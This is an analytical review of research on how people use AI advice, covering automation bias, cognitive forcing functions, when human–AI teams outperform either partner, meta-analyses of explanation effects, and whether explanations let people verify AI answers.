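*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement, even when better information contradicts it. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce this bias. They consider it more promising to get people to engage with the advice and check it, and note that the bias grows when checking takes more effort. Their search excluded conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish many experiments on explanations, so the review covers only part of the evidence.

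Buçinca and colleagues had already tested a way to make people engage. Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Medicine uses checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. The experiment tested three versions for AI advice:

- People answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
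- People waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, which was therefore missing from the list of ingredients beside its advice. Other participants either saw the advice and explanation immediately or had no AI.

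| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Explanation with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but participants still did much worse on these meals than those without an AI. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much of that harm came from the explanations. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so answering first was not clearly better than waiting.

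Forcing also made no difference to overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it, which would cancel most of the gain. Forcing would therefore be most useful where missing an AI error is especially harmful. Researchers also have people answer before seeing the advice when they measure RAIR and RSR, so those experiments may find less overreliance than would occur if people saw the advice straight away.

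*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says people often found the most effective designs in this experiment frustrating or cumbersome, but the average ratings were milder. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64) but did not find the task more difficult. They trusted and liked these designs slightly less, though not significantly so. The trade-off is clearer in the correlations, where people caught more of the AI's errors with the designs they trusted and liked less.

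Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions, including the best replacement, from 2 to 11 per cent in the high half and from 3 to 6 per cent in the low half. Only the first increase was significant, and the researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. But both halves improved significantly and by similar amounts at picking out the ingredient alone, from 8 to 29 per cent in the high half and from 9 to 26 per cent in the low half. The evidence for unequal benefit therefore comes from the harder decision, which few people in either half got right. The high half was also the only group that trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

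Showing people only part of an explanation may have a similar effect. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations reduced overreliance in two studies, one with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar.

Prompting people to reflect does not always help, however. In the diabetes experiment, participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of support. Accuracy did not improve significantly for those who answered reflective questions from the AI or for those who entered their own confidence. Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that text explanations improved decisions, but in their detailed results they attribute the improvement to visual explanations and find no significant gain from text. In both the abstract and the results,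 they report that displaying the AI's confidence helped. With only 18 people per kind of support, the experiment could have missed sizeable effects. Because everyone answered the same question three times in the same order, some of the improvement may also have come from having another chance to think.

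## Doing better together than either does alone

If a person and a model make different mistakes, they could in principle correct each other and achieve complementary performance:

team accuracy > max(person's accuracy, model's accuracy)

The usual standard is only that people do better with AI than without it. Suppose a person is right 60 per cent of the time alone, and 75 per cent of the time with advice from a model that is right 87 per cent of the time. The advice has helped, but the model alone would be more accurate than the person with advice.

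For numerical estimates, such as prices, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compares errors instead of accuracy. The team's error has to be smaller than both the person's and the model's. Averaging their estimates can achieve this. If a person's estimate of a flat's price is $50,000 too high and a model's is $50,000 too low, the average is exactly right.

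### How much room there is for a gain

A team that has to choose between the person's answer and the model's will be wrong whenever both are wrong. Its accuracy therefore has a ceiling:

ceiling = 1 − P(both wrong)

In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people working alone labelled 82 per cent of the reviews correctly and the model 84 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.18 × 0.16 = 2.9 per cent of the reviews, and the team could label about 97 per cent correctly.

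In practice, a review that misleads a person may well mislead a model too. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula for correlated errors:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. The table applies the formula to a person who is right 82 per cent of the time and a model that is right 84 per cent.

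| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Ceiling | Cases on which they disagree | Disagreements the team must settle correctly to match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 28% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 93.6% | 21% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 90.1% | 14% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 86.6% | 7% | 64% |

A team would score 89 per cent if its members' errors were independent and it settled 71 per cent of its disagreements correctly, but if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would have to settle 92 per cent correctly to get the same score. Guo and colleagues also derive a level of correlation above which complementary performance is impossible. Their theorem covers only rules that combine two finished answers and their confidence scores, so it doesn't apply to people who reconsider the case and reach a new answer.

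A team can fall far short of a high ceiling. Pairing a model that is right 84 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions with a coin toss would give a ceiling of 92 per cent, because the coin would be right on half of the questions the model gets wrong. But nobody could tell when to believe the coin. To do better than the model, a team needs some way to recognise which answer is right when its two members disagree.

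Explanations might help people and AI do better together than either does alone, but what they can add is limited. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proves that an explanation is worthless to an ideal decision-maker who already sees the model's prediction and everything the model used to make it. The software computes the explanation from those same inputs, so the explanation adds no new information about the case. Real people overlook things and don't know how much weight each fact deserves, so an explanation can still help them use the information better.

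### Gains that left the team below the model

Many early studies that reported better decisions with explanations compared the human-AI team only with people working alone. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews, of 20 Chicago hotels, came from TripAdvisor, and other crowd workers wrote the fakes. The model was a classifier that adds up a weight for each word, and it correctly classified 87 per cent of the 320 test reviews. Each condition had 80 people, each of whom judged 20 reviews.

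| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Model's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Label and the ten most heavily weighted words, shaded | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (Model alone) | 87.0% |

Shading the words raised people's accuracy by more than ten percentage points over showing the label alone, one of the largest gains from an explanation in this literature. People who instead saw one sentence about the model's accuracy did slightly better, but both groups were much less accurate than the model.

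The gain came mostly from following the model more often. People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model on 78.7 per cent of the reviews. If they had chosen at random when to agree, they would have been right 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71 per cent of the time. They scored 72.5 per cent, so they were at most slightly better than chance at choosing when to disagree.

Two further results suggest that people responded partly to the presence of extra detail. Lai and Tan shaded words at random for one group, who also followed the model significantly more often (73.4 per cent of the time) than people who saw only the label. Other groups read a false statement about the model's accuracy. Even those who read that it was 50 per cent accurate followed it more than people who had no statement. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" largely removed the effect. Still, people followed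 the model significantly more with the real shading than with the random shading, so it apparently also mattered which words were shaded.

Here people had almost nothing to contribute, since on their own they did no better than chance. But Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier experiments where people had some skill. In one, participants predicting people's incomes scored 65 per cent alone and 73 per cent with the model, while the model alone scored 75 per cent. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with plates of food, people scored 46 per cent alone and 74 per cent with the model, and the model alone scored 75 per cent. In the apartment experiments, people's average error was $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the model, compared with $200,000 for the model alone.

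### A model about as accurate as the people

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment so that copying the model would not give the best result. They first measured people's accuracy when working alone, which was 87 per cent on beer reviews, 85 per cent on book reviews and 67 per cent on law-school questions. They then chose examples on which the model was about as accurate, scoring 84 per cent on 50 reviews of each kind and 65 per cent on 20 law-school questions. In total, 1,626 crowd workers took part.

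Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some people also saw explanations, which the researchers designed in three ways:

- One-sided explanations gave only the case for the AI's answer, such as the words that made a review look positive.
- Two-sided explanations also gave the case for the second most likely answer, with the words for each side in different colours.
- Adaptive explanations were one-sided when the AI's confidence was above a threshold and two-sided when it was below. The idea was to make people more sceptical when the AI was more likely to be wrong.

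For the reviews, the adaptive design had a second version in which one of the researchers, instead of LIME, chose a short, convincing phrase for each side. This version tested whether poor automatic explanations were limiting how well people did, as participants in a pilot had complained.

| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
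| People with a one-sided explanation as well | 88% |

The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but the size of the benefit varied. In relative terms, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were 20.1 per cent more accurate than people working alone on the law-school questions, but only 2.2 per cent more accurate on book reviews.

Explanations did not significantly improve on this in any of the tasks, with any of the designs. Phrases chosen by a person did no better than LIME's. On beer reviews, the published statistics imply that the effect of a one-sided explanation was between a loss of about 2.5 percentage points and a gain of about half a point. The experiment was therefore large enough to rule out a gain of much practical importance on that task, although 89 per cent was still well below the 97 per cent possible with independent errors.

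On beer reviews and law-school questions, people who saw one-sided explanations were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy changed little.

The exception was book reviews, where people with one-sided explanations were about 5 per cent more accurate when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. The AI mislabelled eight reviews, so the difference is less than half a review per participant. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. One participant had tried following the AI but "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers". But they also write that people's errors overlapped with the AI's more on book reviews than on the other tasks, which would make its mistakes harder to notice, so their account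 of the exception is uncertain.

Confidence scores, without any explanation, could account for most of the teams' success on beer reviews. The adaptive explanations used a threshold of 89.2 per cent confidence, which split the 50 reviews in half. The AI was right about 24 of the 25 reviews above the threshold, but only 18 of the 25 below. A participant who accepted every AI label above the threshold and judged the other reviews alone, with the usual 82 per cent accuracy, would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 reviews right. That is 89 per cent, the same accuracy that people with confidence scores achieved. This estimate is too high if people also find the reviews below the threshold harder. Of the 90 participants who mentioned the confidence score when asked how they had used the AI, about a quarter described a rule like this, with a cutoff below which they distrusted the AI.

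As intended, the adaptive explanations led people to agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but they did not significantly improve people's accuracy. A person who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one. In the one case where the AI was confident but wrong, the explanation supported only the wrong answer.

Few people seem to have used explanations to check the AI. Among those who saw explanations and described how they used them, 42 per cent said they had used them in some way. About 9 per cent used them to read faster, and only 5 per cent to judge whether the AI's reasoning made sense. If most people treat highlights as a reading aid, explaining the model's reasoning more accurately may not change their decisions much.

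### Pooled results for different baselines

Reviews that pool the results of many experiments appear to contradict each other because they compare the human-AI team with different baselines.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined nine articles on classification tasks. Haag later did the same with 27. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks, with or without explanations, but included only experiments that also tested the AI alone. It used 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers newer systems, drawing on 420 papers about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. For the two analyses of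 explanations, the first column covers only AI advice that came with an explanation.

| | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | Explanations, compared with AI-only advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 | n/a | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | −0.23 | n/a |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 | n/a | 0.09 |
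| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | −0.35 | n/a |

In all four analyses, people do better with AI than without it. On average, though, a person working with AI does worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone, and explanations add little benefit beyond the AI's answer.

Only the last column shows the effect of adding explanations, and its small numbers may still be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The advantage of explanations over AI-only advice was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls from 0.09 to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). In the low-risk studies, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14. On the beer reviews, even the top of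 that range would amount to less than one percentage point.

Even if the average effect is close to zero, explanations could help a lot in some settings and do a lot of harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. The most negative result in their collection came from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), where the AI's predictions tended to help people but explanations gave no further benefit. However, their range is based on only 11 comparisons. They also counted confidence scores as explanations, so by their definition Bansal and colleagues' experiment had no group that saw predictions without explanations and could not be included in this estimate. Haag, who had more studies, found that most of the variation came from five unusual results. Without those five, the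 results agreed fairly closely and averaged 0.10.

The type of explanation does not clearly account for the remaining differences. Of Haag's estimates, only the one for feature attributions is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals reach 0.27 and 0.21, so either could be better than feature attributions.

### An association that does not show explanations work

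In 2026, *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from working with AI in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This need not contradict the previous point, because the gain is measured against people working alone and so includes the benefit of the AI's answer. *AutoAnalysis* reports no such association for the stricter comparison with the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

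The result also comes from comparing different experiments, which may differ in much more than whether they included explanations. If researchers mostly included explanations when testing strong models, people in those experiments would gain more because the AI's answers were better, and explanations would appear to help even if they had no effect. This is a realistic worry, because the gains in *AutoAnalysis* were larger where the AI alone did better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues examined each characteristic separately, made no correction for testing many of them, and state that the analysis does not establish causes. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference for either baseline.

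Haag's comparison with AI-only advice isolates the effect of explanations, though mostly with older classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* covers newer systems but does not isolate that effect.

AI agents searched the literature, selected the papers and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*, which adds some uncertainty to its results. An auditing agent built on another company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the first screening decisions and 83 per cent of the final inclusion decisions, and it found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone uses only 54 of the experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight outliers reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20, but it remains statistically significant.

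### When the person is better than the model

Despite the average shortfall, teams in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 outperformed the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better alone. They fell short of the better partner by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

An experiment illustrates the difference. It used the same procedure for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time.

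| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, so the result depended heavily on that judgement. In the bird task, people and AI together came close to 95 per cent accuracy, the most they could reach if their errors were independent. The people judging hotel reviews overruled the AI too often or in the wrong places, and would have done better by accepting all its answers.

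Improving the AI can raise the team's accuracy and still turn complementary performance into a shortfall, because the AI alone becomes harder to beat. A shortfall therefore doesn't mean that a weaker AI would make a better partner. As models overtake people on more tasks, such shortfalls should become more common even if people keep getting better results from AI. The average shortfall was larger in the newer studies than in the older ones, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show a trend.

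Complementary performance is still possible with recent systems. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which people managed stock with a language model and a conventional planning algorithm. They scored 0.534 on average, about 10 per cent higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of two alternatives, a person with only the algorithm or the language model with only the algorithm. This shows that combining all three was useful, but not whether any explanations contributed.

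How the person and the AI divide the work may matter more than how the AI explains its answers. In most experiments, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and the person then chooses between the two answers. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better by both standards when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This association has the same weaknesses as the one for explanations. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and the average result of those three was positive but far too imprecise to rely on.

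Accuracy may also be the wrong standard for some decisions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, says complementary performance is still elusive and warns that judging teams by accuracy alone could encourage unfair decisions. A team that is slightly less accurate than the model might be preferable if it treats people more fairly. Where the law requires a person to make the decision, the model can't be used alone, so it is more useful to compare the team with people working alone.

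### Learning from feedback

People can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out whether its answers were right. Bansal and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every question, but only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis gave participants this kind of feedback, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026). The typical experiment was a single session of 30 questions without practice.

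Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. The table compares teams with the better partner alone, in standard deviations with 95 per cent intervals.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI gave explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because without feedback people cannot learn which explanations go with mistakes. Someone who sees the AI highlight irrelevant words and then learns that its answer was wrong may recognise the same warning sign later.

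The data give only weak support for that conclusion. None of the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and the experiments that gave feedback differed from the rest in other ways too. Bansal and colleagues, whose three tasks are among the few that combined feedback with explanations, deliberately chose a model no more accurate than the people, which alone makes it easier for a team to beat both partners. When Berger and colleagues accounted for other characteristics, including whether the person or the AI was better alone, the direction of the effects stayed the same. But knowing which partner was better does not show how large the difference was.

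Bansal and colleagues' experiment is also a more direct test, because all participants got feedback and were randomly assigned to see explanations or not. The teams outperformed either people or the AI alone, but they did just as well when they saw only confidence scores. So feedback was not enough to make those explanations useful, at least over 50 reviews or 20 questions. Participants might have needed longer to learn what a bad explanation looks like, especially as the AI made only seven or eight mistakes in each set.

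An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning both feedback and explanations and tracking people's accuracy over several sessions. Only three of the ten papers with feedback reported how performance changed from question to question, and an average over the questions hides any improvement towards the end. Even if practice with feedback helps, feedback will be harder to provide in many jobs than in an experiment. A parole board may wait years to learn whether someone reoffends, and it never learns whether the people it kept in prison would have reoffended if released.

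## Explanations that let a person check the answer

People who can check an answer on the spot don't have to wait for feedback to learn whether it was right. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions about individual cases only by making such checks easier. Their argument has four steps:

1. When a person has the final say, the person and the model together can outdo both of them only if the person accepts right advice more readily than wrong advice.
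2. To tell right advice from wrong, the person has to check it. Someone who cannot check can only trust the model blindly or ignore it.
3. Most explanations, and feature attributions in particular, describe how the model arrived at its answer. This seldom settles whether the answer is right.
4. An explanation therefore leads to complementary performance only as far as it lets the person check the answer for less effort than solving the task would take.

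A description of the model's process can mislead people because a wrong answer may rest on credible reasoning. A right answer may also rest on bad reasoning, and a person who notices this may reject the answer. Someone who is rightly suspicious still has to solve the task from scratch, so the explanation saves no work. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes expose an obvious fault. For example, if a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

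People can also tell good advice from bad without checking it. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the model's answers and confidence scores outperformed both the model and people working alone. The argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about what an explanation can add to answers and confidence scores.

Perfect checking would make people more accurate even with a poor model. If a person always recognised whether the model was right, and solved the task alone when it was wrong, their accuracy would be m + (1 − m)h, where m is the model's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a model that picks the right one of 1,000 categories only 10 per cent of the time. It would still raise a person's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent. With a model that was right 80 per cent of the time,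 the same person would reach 96 per cent.

### Mazes and reviews

For some problems, finding a solution takes a very long time but checking one is quick. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. A network of 20 points has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible colourings, but anyone can check a proposed one by looking at each link once. Computer scientists call such a proposed solution a certificate.

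Fok and Weld compare a certificate to a path drawn through a maze. Someone deciding whether a maze has a way out may need to search all of it. If a model outputs "yes" and highlights a route, the person only has to follow the route and check that it crosses no walls. The comparison is about human effort, because a computer can solve an ordinary maze quickly.

A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that runs through a wall does not prove that there is none. A path to one exit also proves little when the question is which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to each of the three would be enough. But a person could then only compare the lengths of the three paths, and would still have to trust that no exit has a shorter one.

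Highlighted words in a review cannot prove the answer on their own, because the reader still has to check whether the rest of the text outweighs them. For a factual question, one highlighted sentence can be enough. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm settles it.

Psychologists have found something similar in groups working on mathematical problems. One member with the right answer is often enough, because that member can demonstrate it to the others if they know enough to recognise a correct solution. Nobody can demonstrate in this way whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay, so Fok and Weld expect no form of explanation to help much with such predictions.

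They also conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than its verifiability. A valid path shows the way out of the maze even if the model found the exit by some other method.

### When a check is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. The simplest version of this idea is a rule to check when

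chance that the answer is wrong × value of catching the error > effort of checking

If the model is wrong 20 per cent of the time and 10 cents are at stake, checking its answer is worth 0.20 × 10 = 2 cents. Checking is worthwhile only if the person would do the work for less than 2 cents. This calculation assumes that a check always reveals an error and lets the person correct it. If that happens for only half of the errors, a check is worth 1 cent.

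On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the AI's answer much easier to check. Reading an argument about a law-school question may take as much effort as answering the question, which could explain why so many experiments found no benefit.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find the one exit out of four that could be reached in each maze. In most of the studies, a simulated AI named the right exit for 80 per cent of the mazes, close to the 83.5 per cent people scored alone in pilot tests. Its explanation was the path to its chosen exit, and when the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it. The studies share some participants, so the group sizes in the table add up to more than 731.

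| Study | People | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50), with or without a highlighted path | The path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes only |
| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Highlighted path, or the same path in words ("left, up, right") | Less overreliance with the highlighted path on medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 (31 new) | Five displays, on large mazes | No overreliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
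| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | They gave up more on harder mazes, and more for highlighted paths |

On the largest mazes in Study 1, showing the path reduced acceptance of wrong answers by an estimated 1.74 (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 2.76). These figures appear to be log-odds. If so, a person who would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers would accept about 15 per cent of them when shown the path. The path made no difference on the smallest mazes, as the researchers had predicted, since people could solve those at a glance. They had also predicted a benefit on medium mazes but did not find one, although the interval (−0.31 to 2.08) does not rule one out.

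The second study is the most direct test of verifiability, because both groups received the same information and only the effort of using it differed. The written directions were no better than the AI's answer alone. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two displays. They recruited the group with written directions after the first study and compared it with people who had already taken part.

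The perfect result in Study 3 comes from only 15 people, who saw the blue path and each faced about three wrong answers. It is also less impressive because the software had to detect that the path had crossed a wall before it could change the colour, and a system that can detect this could withhold the answer instead.

The bonuses in Study 4 show how much the stakes can change the value of checking. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of these mazes, so by the rule a check was worth a quarter of a cent with the small bonus and 12.5 cents with the large one. At the study's basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes, participants would earn the first sum in less than a second and the second in about 38 seconds. The rule leaves out other reasons they had for checking, since they did not know the error rate and some enjoyed the mazes.

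For Study 5, the researchers adapted a method that psychologists use to put a monetary value on mental effort. People chose repeatedly between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The payment for the explanation option was meant to fall each time they chose it and rise each time they did not, until they had no preference. On medium mazes, people valued a highlighted path about 19 credits (roughly 2 cents) more than written directions. However, the published formula for adjusting the payment mistakenly raises it when someone chooses the explanation twice in a row. If the software used the same formula, the amounts are unreliable.

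Before turning to mazes, the researchers ran two studies in which people answered questions about a Wikipedia text of one or five paragraphs, and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. They stopped both early because no large effect had appeared, and they describe the studies in an appendix without reporting the results. They suspect that even five paragraphs were too easy, because many participants said they had skimmed the text for key words. That fits the cost-benefit account, but the researchers also revised their hypotheses after these studies. The maze results therefore show that the account can hold in a task chosen to suit it, but they are weaker evidence about how often real tasks are like that.

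### Trivia and factual questions

In Quizbowl, a question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first. Players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. A correct answer earns ten points, and an incorrect interruption loses five. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) gave players a computer teammate that searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the closest match to the clues so far. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 enthusiasts, who competed against each other, and 600 from 30 crowd workers, who played alone.

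The software randomly switched three displays on or off for each question. One listed the computer's ten best guesses with their scores. Another showed extracts from the documents that supported its top guess. The third highlighted the words in the question that also appeared in those documents.

Extracts helped the crowd workers most, while enthusiasts gained more from highlights and did better still when they saw both. For a question about Thoreau's essay "Civil Disobedience", the extract described his refusal to pay a poll tax because of the Mexican-American War. Three enthusiasts who saw it answered correctly before half the question had appeared. Nobody without the extract answered correctly until 72 per cent had appeared.

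The displays also made the crowd workers overconfident. With help, they interrupted about as early as the enthusiasts but were less accurate, and they were worse at telling useful suggestions from misleading ones. Checking an extract quickly is of limited use to someone who doesn't know enough to judge it. Three enthusiasts also made a mistake, rejecting the correct guess, Copernicus, after reading in an extract that a preface to his book "was not actually by him".

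González, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, tested error detection more directly. They gave each of 525 crowd workers 40 questions that people had typed into Google, with a model's answer to each. The model had found the answers in Wikipedia, and half were wrong. Participants gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting an answer. Some heard the answers from a synthetic voice and others read them on a screen. Everyone who received an explanation also received the model's confidence, which the researchers had corrected to match its real error rate.

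| What people received | Accuracy of accepting or rejecting |
|---|---|
| Spoken: answer only | 57.2% |
| Spoken: answer and confidence | 68.1% |
| Spoken: also the sentence containing the answer | 75.6% |
| Spoken: also the whole paragraph | 70.4% |
| Spoken: also a one-sentence summary written by a person | 71.3% |
| On screen: answer, confidence and sentence | 74.7% |
| On screen: answer, confidence and paragraph | 77.6% |

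A one-sentence spoken explanation raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points over confidence alone, a far larger gain than the average in Haag's pooled results. People accepted 34 per cent of the wrong answers instead of 40, and the overall figures imply that they accepted about 85 per cent of the right ones instead of 76. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) therefore rose from about 1.0 to 1.5. A spoken paragraph was not significantly better than confidence alone, probably because listeners could not skim it or go back. Most of them said it was too long.

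The on-screen results are harder to interpret because no group saw the answer and confidence on a screen without an explanation. The choice of questions also favoured explanations, because the researchers removed questions for which the model had found the right answer in a passage that did not support it. On those questions, a careful person who checked the passage would reject a correct answer.

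The gain may also have come from new information. People in this experiment had no other access to Wikipedia, whereas highlighted words in a beer review point to text that the reader can already see. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, suggested that explanations had worked because they gave people knowledge they lacked. The published version adds that a single good explanation can let people verify an answer. An experiment to separate these two accounts would have to give everyone the article and highlight the key sentence for only some of them. Vasconcelos and colleagues did roughly that in their abandoned Wikipedia studies and found no large effect.

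Even a relevant passage did not always help people reject a wrong answer. In about 60 to 65 per cent of the cases that commonly misled people, the passage made the answer plausible without confirming it. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the model named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence that described him as a Portuguese friar. In another 30 to 35 per cent, the passage shared misleading words with the question. The model answered that baseball's National League had 30 teams, but the passage described 30 teams playing in two leagues, "with 15 teams in each league". Many people accepted the wrong answer even though the explanation contained the correct one.

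### How well the published studies fit

Fok and Weld support their argument with a list of 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they record whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the human-AI team achieved complementary performance.

| | Team beat both partners | Team beat both, but also did so without explanations | Team did not beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
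| Explanation enabled verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The fit is perfect, but they coded the studies after the results had been published. They give no coding rule and don't mention using raters who were unaware of the results. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, but they code it only as yes or no in the table.

Some of Fok and Weld's codes are debatable. They code the explanations for the law-school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as not enabling verification, but those questions test logic, and a reader can check a logical argument step by step. If Fok and Weld had coded these explanations as verifiable, the table would have included a verifiable explanation that added no benefit beyond that of confidence scores.

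Counting the negative results overstates their strength as evidence. In many of those experiments, such as Lai and Tan's with hotel reviews, the model was much more accurate than the people, so a person using the model was unlikely to outperform the model alone, whatever explanation it came with.

The five positive results also fit less well than the table implies:

- Feng and Boyd-Graber do not compare their teams with the computer alone. González and colleagues write that this model was considerably more accurate than its users. The table lists the explanations as rationales, but the display that helped enthusiasts most was a set of highlighted words, which is the kind of explanation that the argument expects to fail.
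- González and colleagues did not have people answer the questions alone. Participants could only accept or reject, and rejecting a wrong answer does not supply a right one. The team could therefore answer at most half of the questions correctly, no more than the model alone. What improved was people's ability to recognise its errors.
- Vasconcelos and colleagues report that highlighted paths made people more accurate on large mazes than the AI's answer alone did. That is a comparison with AI-only advice, not with each partner working alone.
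- In the remaining two studies people could converse with a language model, so they could do much more than check a fixed explanation.

One of the three ambiguous results comes from the experiment with matched patches of bird photographs. Fok and Weld code it as unclear in their table, but elsewhere in the paper they cite it as a case where explanations exposed the model's errors and led to complementary performance.

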